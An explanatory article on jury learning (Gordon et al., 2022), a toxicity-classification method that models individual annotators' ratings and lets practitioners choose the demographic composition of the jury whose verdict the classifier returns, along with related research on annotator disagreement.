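# Jury Learning (Gordon et al., 2022): Choosing Whose Labels a Classifier Follows

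## What goes wrong when a classifier learns the majority's labels?

When annotators disagree about a label, such as whether an online comment is toxic, ordinary machine learning uses the majority's label, usually without anyone having decided that it should. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes an alternative, a method called jury learning. It predicts how each person who labelled a dataset would label a new item, and it lets the practitioner (whoever builds or runs the classifier) choose which of those people, and in what proportions, form the "jury" whose verdict the classifier returns. Six researchers at Stanford University and one at Apple presented the method at the 2022 CHI conference, a large academic meeting on human-computer interaction.

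### Two routes to a majority voice

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. For toxicity, the practitioner collects a large set of comments and pays annotators, typically crowd workers, to mark each one toxic or not toxic. Several annotators label each comment, since any one of them may be careless. When they disagree, the practitioner keeps the majority's answer as the comment's "ground truth" and discards the rest. The model trains on these majority-vote labels and is usually tested against majority-vote labels too, so dissenting answers count in neither its training nor its test score.

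An invented example gives a sense of how lopsided this can get. Suppose a group makes up 10% of annotators, and its members all find a certain kind of remark toxic that nobody else minds. The practitioner draws five annotators at random for each comment. At least one member of the group is among the five on 41% of comments, so the group's view does get into the raw data fairly often. But it takes three of the five to win the vote, and the chance of that is

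$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9%. Out of a hundred such remarks, roughly one ends up with the label "toxic", and a model trained on the hundred will learn that remarks of this kind are fine. A group with 30% of the annotators would carry the vote on 16% of comments. Paying for more annotators per comment makes things worse for the small group, because a bigger panel resembles the whole pool more closely: with nine annotators instead of five, the 10% group's chance of a majority drops below 0.1%.

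Gordon and colleagues point out that training on all five labels instead of the majority vote changes less than one might hope. An ordinary model gives one output per comment, and training pushes that output towards the value that makes the average error smallest. Suppose the same kind of remark gets nine "not toxic" labels (0) for every "toxic" label (1). If the model outputs $q$, its average squared error is $0.9q^2 + 0.1(1-q)^2$, which is smallest at $q = 0.1$. The practitioner still needs a yes or a no, and any cut-off near one half turns 0.1 into "not toxic", so the minority's labels raise the score from 0 to 0.1 without changing the decision.

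### When a vote is sound

The Marquis de Condorcet gave a good argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be. For example, five annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best panel is a single person. Condorcet's argument suits questions like whether a photograph contains a cat, because annotators who disagree about it have mostly made careless mistakes, and these are independent enough for a vote to correct them.

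All of these assumptions are doubtful for toxicity. There may be no correct answer for the vote to find, since a remark can hurt one reader and amuse another without either being mistaken. If there is a correct answer, people with similar backgrounds may well make the same mistake about it, so their votes are not independent. The annotators most likely to recognise it can also be scarce. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) mentions interviews about labelling aggression in gang-related tweets, where annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students. Such annotators are very rare on generic crowd-work platforms, so they are outvoted.

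Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, and later John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, wrote of a tyranny of the majority, in which a majority repeatedly uses its votes to override a minority and harm it. Losing a vote is not an injury in itself. Tocqueville asked where a person wronged in this way could appeal, and concluded that the majority controlled every office, including the jury, which he saw as the majority with the power to pass judgement. Majority-vote labels come close to this tyranny when the same people are outvoted on comment after comment and the comments attack them, but not when there is scattered disagreement about whether a swear word is rude.

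Gordon and colleagues object to "strict, unexamined majoritarianism", and mainly to the "unexamined" part, since their own juries also decide by majority or by average. They want to end the practice of letting whoever happened to take the labelling job decide, without anyone checking who those people were. This position is easier to defend than a claim that minorities should win, but it also promises minorities less, because a practitioner can examine the majority, approve of it and change nothing.

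### How much annotators disagree

These problems matter because annotators often disagree. The best evidence of this, at least for toxicity, comes from the dataset on which jury learning was later built. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most of them rated 20 comments each, from a pool of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). Five people rated each comment. All the annotators were also asked about their age, gender, race, sexuality, religion, politics and experience of harassment, information that toxicity datasets often leave out.

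All five annotators gave the same rating on only 15% of comments. When Gordon and colleagues reduced the scale to a yes or no, counting any rating of 1 or more as toxic, two annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time, compared with 50% if they had answered by coin toss.

That figure uses a low cut of 1, so a rating of "slightly toxic" against one of "not at all toxic" counts as a full disagreement. More importantly, Kumar and colleagues sought out contested comments. They sorted candidate comments by their scores from Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service run by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, and ran a pilot to see which scores drew the most disagreement. They then took half of the final dataset from the band between 0.5 and 0.8, where agreement was lowest. A platform's ordinary traffic is mostly harmless and would show much less disagreement, but the contested comments are the ones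 where it matters whose labels the classifier follows.

The disagreement also follows who people are. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changes the odds that an annotator rates a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits fixed:

| Annotator's trait | Compared with | Odds of rating a comment toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion "very important" | Religion not important | 1.84 times |
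| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 times |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 times |

If 20% of otherwise similar people would call a comment toxic, odds 1.64 times as high mean that about 29% of LGBTQ+ annotators would. Women and men did not differ significantly. The largest effect in the table is for very religious annotators, who make up 31% of the sample. They are not the group people usually have in mind when they worry about silenced minorities, so anyone who wants dissenting labels to count has to specify which groups' dissent they mean.

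*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) uses the same data to examine whether these differences lead to harm. It simulates moderation by panels of annotators, based on their answers about whether each comment should be removed, and measures what share of the toxicity perceived by each group is removed. The simulations used one panel mix that matched the US population and three that were less representative. Across these mixes, moderation removed 9% to 11% of the toxicity perceived by lesbian, gay and bisexual users, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group under all four mixes. These results come from a simulation and do not describe any actual platform. The gap appears in the main version, where a single randomly chosen moderator decides each comment, and it persists when a majority of five decides, with a model filling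 in votes that annotators never cast. The gap therefore comes partly from who is in the pool, and dropping the majority vote would not remove it.

### What the test scores hide

Toxicity classifiers score well even though many people disagree with their labels. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined this discrepancy in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. The usual score is ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. On a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, with four to ten annotators for each, the best published model had reached 0.95, and toxicity detection looked nearly solved.

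That score measures agreement with majority-vote labels. Gordon and colleagues wanted to measure agreement with individual annotators, without penalizing a classifier for labels that were mistakes. So they estimated how often annotators slip, using about 100,000 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment more than once. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability $p$ each time, two of their answers will differ with probability $r = 2p(1-p)$. They measured $r$ from the repeated labels and solved for $p$, the slip rate. In one band of contested comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%. Removing the estimated slips leaves an estimate of each annotator's settled opinion.

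They then scored an imaginary perfect classifier that always returns the majority's label. It gets 1.0 against majority-vote labels by construction, but only 0.73 against settled opinions, which they treat as a ceiling for any classifier that must give one answer per comment. The often-quoted fall "from 0.95 to 0.73" compares the best published score with this ceiling, so the two numbers come from different classifiers. A single real model they tested had a similar drop, from 0.973 to 0.726. A different method of estimating the slips put the ceiling at 0.81, which is still a large drop from 1.0.

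In the same test, the perfect classifier reproduced only 49% of the settled "toxic" judgements. The rest came from annotators who disagreed with the majority about the comment they were judging.

Condorcet's theorem suggests that following the majority should work on questions with a clear answer, and the results roughly fit. Always giving the majority's answer agreed with 99.7% of people's settled opinions on which meaning of a word a sentence uses and 91.1% on what a small photograph shows, but only 62.6% on whether a news article is credible.

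### Earlier remedies

Researchers knew about the disagreement among annotators well before 2022 and had tried to address it in several ways. Clearer instructions help when annotators are confused, but Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree. Work on algorithmic fairness mostly deals with outcomes, such as requiring that a platform remove Black users' comments as often as White users' comments. It doesn't address whose judgement decides which comments to remove.

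A more direct approach is to train the model to predict the whole spread of labels, so that it outputs "40% of annotators would call this toxic" instead of a verdict. This keeps the disagreement visible, but the platform must still decide whether to remove the comment, and the percentage doesn't show who the 40% are. A practitioner might well want to side with them if they are the people the comment attacks, but probably not if they are a random mix of readers.

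Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues came nearer to jury learning by modelling annotators individually. Their network has a shared language model, which turns a comment into a list of numbers, and a separate small output layer for each annotator, trained only on the comments that annotator had labelled. They tested it on hate speech with 18 annotators and on six emotions with 82. Across all seven tasks, it did as well as or better than training on majority-vote labels, and the variation among its predictions for different annotators tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty. They then combined the predicted labels by majority vote, but noted that other methods were possible, and Gordon and colleagues pursued that possibility. Separate layers would also be harder to train on the Kumar dataset, where most of the 17,280 annotators had labelled only 20 comments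 each, compared with an average of about 4,800 posts for each hate-speech annotator.

A practitioner could instead collect a new dataset from the people whose views matter. For example, someone running a forum for LGBTQ+ users could hire mostly LGBTQ+ annotators and let them vote. Gordon and colleagues accept that this works when the practitioner has the money and knows in advance who those people are. But they object that most practitioners reuse somebody else's datasets, and so cannot tell that a group they care about disagrees with the majority. The choice of annotators is also fixed once the labels are collected, so a new community or topic means paying for new labels.

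WeBuildAI, an earlier framework for participatory design, had the people affected by a system build models of their own beliefs, and gave each model one vote in the group's decision. Gordon and colleagues agreed that stakeholders' views belong inside the system. They also wanted practitioners to be able to settle disagreements between stakeholders explicitly, using existing kinds of labelled dataset and without giving up the accuracy of modern language models.

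Large language models are now taking over the work of Perspective API, which shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool. The question of whose judgement the software copies remains. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) observes that when a model takes its policy from a prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition of toxicity. These models also don't simply reproduce the crowd's view. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 51% of the harmless news comments that contained "you" four or more times, while a single human annotator flagged 10%.

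## How does jury learning turn annotators into a jury?

The model learns to predict each annotator's labels before the practitioner chooses the jurors, so one trained model can serve as many different classifiers. This requires the dataset to record the traits the practitioner might want to select jurors by.

Suppose the moderator of a forum for parents is setting up a classifier, and someone posts: "Mothers who go back to work after six weeks don't love their babies."

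### Filling the seats

The moderator starts with twelve empty seats, the usual size of an American jury, but can choose any number that the dataset can fill. For each seat, the moderator completes what Gordon and colleagues call a juror sheet, which describes who may sit there. The description can be broad (a woman) or narrow (a Black LGBTQ+ woman). The moderator can also pick particular annotators from the dataset.

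*Who Decides?* (2022), a plain-language account from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests a twelve-person jury for such a forum, with six women and eight parents. Those totals allow anywhere from two to six mothers, and a jury with two might well judge this comment differently from a jury with six. With juror sheets, the moderator must either decide how many jurors are mothers or knowingly leave it to chance. The moderator might ask for six mothers, two fathers and four men without children.

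The software rejects a group with too few annotators for repeated sampling and prompts the practitioner to collect more data. This is more likely with a narrower juror sheet, because fewer annotators match it.

### From ratings to a verdict

The model predicts a rating from 0 to 4 for every annotator in the dataset. The software then randomly draws a jury of six mothers, two fathers and four childless men, and combines their twelve predicted ratings into one decision. It repeats this with new juries of the same composition; Gordon and colleagues used 100 juries in their tests. The verdict is the median of the juries' decisions.

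The software can combine a jury's ratings in two ways. For a yes-or-no task, each juror votes and the majority wins. For a task with scores, the software takes the average. Gordon and colleagues used averaging for toxicity, counting an average of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more as toxic. The two methods can give different results. Suppose seven jurors would rate the comment 0.5 and five would rate it 2.5. The jury would vote seven to five that the comment is not toxic, but its average score of 1.33 would count as toxic. Averaging lets a minority prevail when its members feel strongly and the majority is nearly indifferent, so a practitioner who cares about minorities has to choose how to combine the ratings as well as how to allocate the seats.

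Along with the verdict, the moderator sees how often the juries disagreed, for example that 85% of them came out "toxic" and 15% "not toxic". Juries agree with each other more than individual jurors do, so this doesn't mean that 85% of people object to the comment. If two thirds of the eligible annotators would vote "toxic", about 82% of twelve-person juries would have a majority for "toxic" and another 11% would be tied. The percentage measures only how much the outcome depends on which mothers happened to be picked, not whether the model predicts their votes correctly.

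The moderator can then open a single jury and inspect its members. For each juror, the interface shows the predicted rating, the person's background, the comments they actually labelled and the model's error rate on them. It also shows where the juror falls in the spread of predictions for everyone in the same group, so that the moderator doesn't mistake one mother's rating for the view of mothers in general. Gordon and colleagues wanted to avoid the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. They admit that a single verdict can still encourage it. The median of many juries is usually close to the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by seats, so most of the variation among mothers is visible in the interface but has little effect on the verdict.

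### Predicting one person's rating

Jury learning depends on predicting how a particular person would rate a comment that nobody has rated. Gordon and colleagues treated this task as similar to film recommendation, where a service predicts a viewer's rating from their history and the ratings of similar viewers.

A film service can usually also use other people's ratings of the film. A new film has no ratings, which engineers call a "cold start" problem. For a film service this is temporary, but for a toxicity classifier it arises with every comment, because the classifier's job is to judge comments that no annotator has seen. The model has to work from the text, using what the new comment has in common with comments that the annotator did label. There is no cold start for annotators, because each has labelled at least 20 comments, but this means that someone who has labelled nothing can't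 be a juror.

The model describes each pairing of a comment and an annotator with three kinds of embedding, meaning lists of numbers learned in training:

- The content embedding represents the comment. It comes from BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on English tweets, which Gordon and colleagues first tuned on a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw.
- The annotator embedding represents one person and nobody else.
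- The group embeddings represent traits, such as being a parent or a conservative. Everyone with the trait shares the same numbers.

The group embeddings matter because there is so little data on each person. Gordon and colleagues gave each annotator embedding 32 numbers, but most annotators had supplied only about 20 ratings, too few to determine those numbers on their own. A group embedding can draw on many more ratings. For instance, at least 1,774 of the annotators are Black, and together they gave more than 35,000 ratings. The model can use what it learns from the group as a reasonable first guess about a member, so the annotator embedding only has to record how that person differs. However, the model may rely too heavily on the group and treat its members as more alike than they are.

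The next step is to combine the embeddings. The simplest way would be to add them, giving each comment a basic score and each annotator a fixed correction for being strict or lenient. Gordon and colleagues note that Kumar's team had made predictions for individuals far more accurate with one such correction per annotator. But a fixed correction would treat a strict annotator as equally strict about everything. A religious juror may be harsh on mockery of religion and relaxed about swearing, and a jury chosen by trait is only useful if the model can represent such differences.

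So the model has to multiply features as well as add them. TensorFlow's *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)*, a tutorial for the software library Gordon and colleagues built on, gives the example of a shop that sells blenders. Knowing that a customer bought bananas helps a little in predicting whether they want a blender, and so does knowing that they bought cookbooks, but knowing that they bought both helps much more than the two facts considered separately. Engineers call such a combination a feature cross.

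Wang, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions*, designed a network that builds these crosses directly. It joins all the embeddings end to end into one long list, $x_0$, and passes the list through several cross layers. Each layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_0\,x_l^{\top} w_l + b_l + x_l,$$

where $x_l$ is the list that enters layer $l$, and $w_l$ and $b_l$ are weights learned in training. The term $x_l^{\top} w_l$ is a weighted sum of everything in the current list, so it is a single number. The layer multiplies the original list by that number, then adds the constants $b_l$ and the list it started with.

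Take a list with only two entries: $c$, which is 1 if the comment mocks religion, and $r$, which is 1 if the annotator is religious. Let the weights be 0 and 0.8, and leave out the constants. After one layer the first entry is

$$c + 0.8\,c\,r.$$

It comes to 1.8 when a religious annotator reads a mocking comment, 1 when anyone else reads that comment, and 0 when anyone reads a comment about football. (The entries in real embeddings don't have such clear labels.) Each further layer multiplies by the original list again, so the three layers that Gordon and colleagues used can combine up to four features at a time, such as something in the text with an annotator's gender, politics and individual habits.

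Gordon and colleagues cite a later version of the network, whose formula appears in TensorFlow's *tfrs.layers.dcn.Cross*, the reference page for the library's cross layer. Leaving out an optional extra term, it is

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The original layer multiplies every entry of $x_0$ by the same number. Here $W_l$ is a whole grid of weights, so each entry has a multiplier of its own and the layer can learn which particular pairs of features matter. An ordinary "deep" network works alongside the cross layers to pick up patterns that are not neat products, and a final layer turns the result into one predicted rating.

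It is hard to tell how much the cross layers contribute, because Gordon and colleagues tested their model without the annotator embeddings but didn't report a test without the cross layers. In the tutorial's blender example, which uses data generated from exactly such products of features, a cross network with 16 learned numbers had an average error of 0.0001, against 0.0933 for an ordinary network with 166,401. On real film ratings, the errors were 0.9326 with cross layers and 0.9350 without, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

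Training goes through the ratings one at a time, with no majority vote anywhere. The model predicts what annotator $a$ would give comment $i$, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared error

$$\sum_{(i,a)} \left(r_{ia} - \hat r_{ia}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{ia}$ is the real rating and $\hat r_{ia}$ the predicted one. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the model also receives the annotator's identity, so training pushes it towards the rating expected from that person instead of the average opinion. When it knows little about the person, it falls back towards the average of similar people.

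Gordon and colleagues trained the whole model for two epochs (passes through the data), then froze BERTweet and trained the other parts for eight more. They stopped training BERTweet early because it had already learned a great deal about language, and models of its type start to memorise their training examples after a few epochs. The other parts started from random numbers and needed longer. Training ran on one machine with a single graphics card.

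### Which errors the median absorbs

Some of these predictions will be badly wrong, and taking the median limits their effect. Suppose five juries have averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.9, and the last jury includes a few annotators whom the model has misjudged. The mean is 1.38, and it would rise to 1.6 if the last jury's average were 4. The median is 1.1 in both cases, because it depends on the last jury's average being above the middle value but not on how far above.

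Statisticians call this a median of means. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) describes the standard form, which splits the data into separate blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A bad data point can distort only its own block's average, so the median remains an acceptable estimate if there are at least twice as many blocks as bad points.

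Juries are not separate blocks, though, because the same annotator can sit on many of them. Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard (2020), in *K-bMOM*, worked out what happens when each block is a fresh random draw from the whole dataset. If a share $p$ of annotators are badly modelled, a jury of $n$ people avoids all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. With many juries, the median is safe as long as more than half of them are clean, which requires

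$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{2^{1/n}}.$$

For twelve seats the limit is about 5.6%, assuming a bad value can be arbitrarily large. On a scale from 0 to 4, though, one misjudged juror can shift a jury's average by at most a third of a point, so crossing the limit distorts the verdict but doesn't make it useless.

The protection also depends on how the practitioner filled the seats. If six seats go to a group with only twelve annotators, each of them sits on half of all the juries. If the practitioner names all twelve jurors individually, every jury is the same, so taking the median has no effect. The protection works best for large, loosely defined groups, but the people a practitioner most wants to hear from may be few.

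Gordon and colleagues say that the method is weaker against errors that affect most or all jurors. If the model misses the sarcasm in a comment and puts everyone's rating 0.5 too low, every jury's average falls by 0.5, the median falls from 1.1 to 0.6, and a toxic comment passes as harmless. Errors about a single group can also affect every jury. If the model underestimates how much mothers mind the comment about working mothers, and mothers hold six of the twelve seats on every jury, half of that error goes into every average, and drawing more juries won't remove it. If the juries largely agreed, the wrong verdict would look reliable.

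### Juries that change with the comment

The parents' forum used the same jury composition for every comment. Because the model predicts how every annotator would label a comment, the practitioner can also change the composition from comment to comment. Gordon and colleagues call this a conditional jury and compare it to academic peer review, where each paper gets its own reviewers.

Gordon et al.'s sample code fixes six seats and assigns the other six according to a tweet's hashtags. Those six go to women if the tweet contains #metoo, or otherwise to Black jurors if it contains #blm. They also imagine a news-sharing site that assigns four seats according to a story's section, so that women fill them for stories about women's rights. For comments without labels such as hashtags or sections, they suggest first using software to sort the comments by topic.

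This brings the jury closer to the people a comment concerns, but it makes the verdict depend on a second classifier, the rule that decides what the comment is about. A rule based on hashtags misses abuse that carries no hashtag. The order of the conditions also matters. In the sample code, a tweet with both hashtags gets six extra women and no extra Black jurors, even though it may be about Black women. A practitioner who notices this can fix it by adding another condition.

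### The nearest jury that would decide otherwise

A user whose comment was removed might ask whether a different jury would have kept it. Gordon and colleagues answer with a counterfactual jury, which reverses the decision with the smallest change to the original jury's composition.

Suppose there are $K$ groups. Group $k$ holds $p_k$ of the twelve seats, and $s_k$ is the rating predicted for it. The jury's average is then

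$$v_p = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k s_k.$$

If the average is 1 or less, so that the comment counts as not toxic, the software looks for a new allocation $p^*$ that solves

$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k^* = 12, \quad v_{p^*} > 1, \quad p_k^* \in \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}.$$

Suppose group A would rate a comment 0.6 and group B would rate it 1.6. With eight seats for A and four for B, the average is $(8 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 1.6)/12 = 0.93$, which is below 1, so the comment is classified as not toxic. Moving one seat from A to B raises the average to $(7 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 1.6)/12 = 1.02$, and the comment is classified as toxic. If both groups had rated the comment below 1, no mix of the two would have changed the decision, and the user would learn that the jury's composition wasn't the reason for it.

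Gordon and colleagues describe this as a quadratic program that off-the-shelf convex solvers can handle. Strictly, it is an integer problem because seats must be whole, and an ordinary convex solver can only approximate it by allowing fractions. In the example, such a solver would move just over 0.8 of a seat, and rounding to one gives the right answer. But if both groups' ratings were 0.05 lower, it would move about 1.4 seats, and rounding to one would leave the average at 0.97, still not toxic. When there are few groups, a computer can check every possible division of seats. For example, there are 18,564 ways to divide twelve seats among seven racial categories. With many combined identities, the practitioner would need a solver built for whole numbers.

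The formula measures the size of a change by squaring the change in each group's seats and adding the squares. Moving two seats from A to B gives a total of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. Moving one seat from A to B and another from C to D also moves two seats, but gives a total of 4. The method looks for the smallest total, so it favors changes spread over several groups.

The formula also uses a single rating for each group and leaves out the repeated draws, so it can show a clear reversal when juries are closely split. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 1, about 41% of juries with eight A's and four B's would find the comment toxic, and the extra B seat would raise this only to about 52%.

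### How far the legal comparison goes

Gordon and colleagues borrow two features of American juries, that a group votes in place of a single decision maker and that someone selects the group. They leave out deliberation. The model predicts each juror's rating separately, so jurors can't persuade each other, point out something the others missed, or bully anyone into agreeing. The annotators never see the comment being classified and don't know they are on a jury.

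Another difference is that the practitioner can choose all the jurors alone, whereas the two sides in an American court argue over who may sit. Gordon and colleagues say that a platform could involve its users in the choice, and in their news-sharing example the founder agrees on a jury with members of the community, but the software doesn't require this.

Later work on "LLM juries" uses the word "jury" differently. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, assembles panels of large language models to score other models' writing. Each juror is a model giving its own score, not a model of a particular person.

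## How well can a model predict each juror's vote?

Gordon and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 comments it had not seen in training, using 24,545 ratings from 11,262 annotators. They measured its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. If the model predicts 1.4 for someone who gave the comment a 2, the error is 0.6.

### The 2022 accuracy tests

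The baseline classifier, which makes one prediction per comment regardless of who is judging, had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.90. A cut-down version of jury learning, which used annotators' group traits but not their individual identities, had an MAE of 0.81. The full version had an MAE of 0.61. So group traits reduced the error by 0.09, and adding individual identities reduced it by another 0.20.

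Gordon and colleagues call the improvement over the baseline "not necessarily surprising", because only their model is given information about who is judging. Suppose five annotators rate a comment 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4. The best single prediction is 1, with an average error of (1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1.4, so no model that makes one prediction for all five can do better. A model that predicts each annotator's rating separately can reduce this error just by learning which annotators are strict and which are lenient. The 2022 tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from this and how much from learning what kinds of comment each annotator objects to.

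Among racial groups, the gain was largest for Black annotators, whose MAE fell from 1.12 to 0.65. It fell from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators, from 0.87 to 0.60 for White annotators, and from 0.87 to 0.57 for Hispanic annotators. About 80% of the annotators in the test were White, so the baseline's single prediction was probably closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators'. The model predicted the ratings of 424 Hispanic annotators slightly better than those of 9,087 White annotators, although Gordon and colleagues had worried that it would do worse on small groups because it has to rely more on other people's ratings to predict theirs.

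An error of 0.61 is still large for one juror, since one point separates "not at all toxic" from "slightly toxic". A jury's average should be more accurate, because some of the errors cancel. The dataset had no comments with twelve annotators, so Gordon and colleagues took comments that ten people had rated and treated those ten as a jury. They compared the average of the ten real ratings with the average of the model's ten predictions. Over 550 juries, the MAE was 0.27, against 0.41 for the baseline. These juries were the people who had happened to label each comment, which should have suited the baseline. Jury learning still did better, because the average of only ten ratings depends on who gave them.

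If the model's errors about different jurors were independent and averaged out to zero, ten of them would shrink the MAE from 0.61 to about $0.61/\sqrt{10} = 0.19$. The real figure of 0.27 suggests that some errors affect the whole jury. A rough calculation gives the size of this shared part. If $\rho$ is the correlation between errors about two jurors on the same comment, and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, then

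$$\left(\frac{0.27}{0.61}\right)^2 = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{10},$$

which gives $\rho \approx 0.11$. In that case the MAE would level off at about 0.2 however many jurors sat. That is enough to flip a verdict when the jury's true average is close to the cut-off of 1.

### Does the model need to know the group if it knows the person?

The 2022 tests didn't include a model that distinguishes individual annotators but isn't given their group traits. The fall from 0.90 to 0.81 therefore shows that traits help when the model has no other information about the annotator, but not whether they still help once it has the annotator's own ratings.

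Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, ran this comparison on 5,002 annotators from the same dataset, with a different architecture. They took the design of Mostafazadeh Davani's team, which has a separate output layer for each annotator, and inserted a layer for each demographic group. For example, all women's ratings passed through one layer and all men's through another. The researchers tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately.

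Extra layers can improve a model just by making it bigger. To control for this, they also trained versions with the annotators shuffled randomly among the groups, without changing the size of each group. If demographic information were useful, the models with real groups should have done better than those with random ones.

Group layers did not measurably improve the model's predictions. The score was macro F1, which runs up to 100 and gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic ratings. For women, it was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences for any group was statistically significant. However, scores for the 23 non-binary annotators varied so much between runs that the test was unlikely to detect a benefit for them.

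Kumar's team had found clear differences between groups in the same data, but such differences don't necessarily help a model predict one person's rating. The ecological fallacy is a problem for models as well as for people reading a verdict. Suppose 29% of LGBTQ+ annotators and 20% of other annotators would call a comment toxic. That difference is easy to detect over thousands of ratings, but the best guess for any one annotator in either group is still "not toxic", so knowing the trait doesn't change the prediction. The annotator's own 20 or so ratings can reveal more, including habits unrelated to demographics.

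Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test combinations of traits, such as gender with education, and they expected group layers to help more on comments about those groups. They also note that their result may not apply to jury learning, which represents traits differently. Even if it does, a practitioner could still fill seats by trait. Seating Black jurors requires data on which annotators are Black, though the model may not need that data to predict their ratings.

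### Jurors who have labelled nothing

Traits would be most valuable if they let a model predict how people who had never labelled anything would vote. A forum could then describe its members and get a jury of them without collecting any labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) with Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They used five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Before each text, they put the annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, both, or neither. They trained each version 30 times to make sure that small differences were not due to chance.

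For people whose ratings were in the training data, demographics improved predictions of how they would rate new texts, but ID numbers improved them far more. Adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. This matches the 2023 result and extends it to combinations of traits. IDs also helped the model reproduce the spread of ratings on the texts people disagreed about most.

For people who were not in the training data, adding demographics or IDs improved predictions only negligibly over the text alone. A new ID can't help because the model has seen no ratings attached to it, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to ratings.

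Orlikowski and colleagues investigated why demographics had seemed useful for familiar people by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of traits with annotators who shared a common one. In the intimacy dataset, 16 annotators were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high-school education or less. Demographics improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique profiles. The model had apparently used the description to identify the man and learned his habits, rather than anything about Black men in their thirties.

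This suggests that a description of a juror can't replace the juror's own labels. If a dataset contains few trans annotators, a practitioner has to recruit more of them. Each new annotator may not need to rate much, since about 20 ratings from most annotators were enough for the 2022 results. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which predicts ratings from annotators' backgrounds, also leaves out anyone with fewer than 20 labels.

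### A conflicting result from the same dataset

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found nearly the opposite on the toxicity data, where descriptions of annotators helped a great deal and IDs didn't. They used RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than Llama, and put a few plain sentences about the annotator in front of each comment. These sentences gave demographics and survey answers about which kinds of site the annotator used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

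The table compares their errors with those from 2022. Both teams tested on 5,000 comments, though with slightly different lists of traits.

| What the model knows besides the comment | MAE, Gordon and colleagues | MAE, Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ID | Not tested | 0.92 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | Not tested | 0.69 |
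| Demographics, survey answers and ID | Not tested | 0.74 |

The way Fleisig and colleagues made the IDs may explain this. The responses they used had no IDs, so they assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. An ID therefore added no information to the full description. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator, so most full descriptions identified a single person. The model with the lowest error may have recognised individuals by their descriptions, as Llama did with unique profiles. This is an inference, because Fleisig and colleagues didn't test the model on new people.

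Identifying individual annotators probably isn't the full explanation. In a smaller test, the model received only the annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem. About 31 annotators on average shared each combination of answers, so the answers identified hardly anyone, but the MAE was still 0.79, as good as with full demographics. The opinion question was the most useful of the three. People's attitudes to toxic comments may predict their ratings better than their demographics do, and none of the three other teams' tests included such a question.

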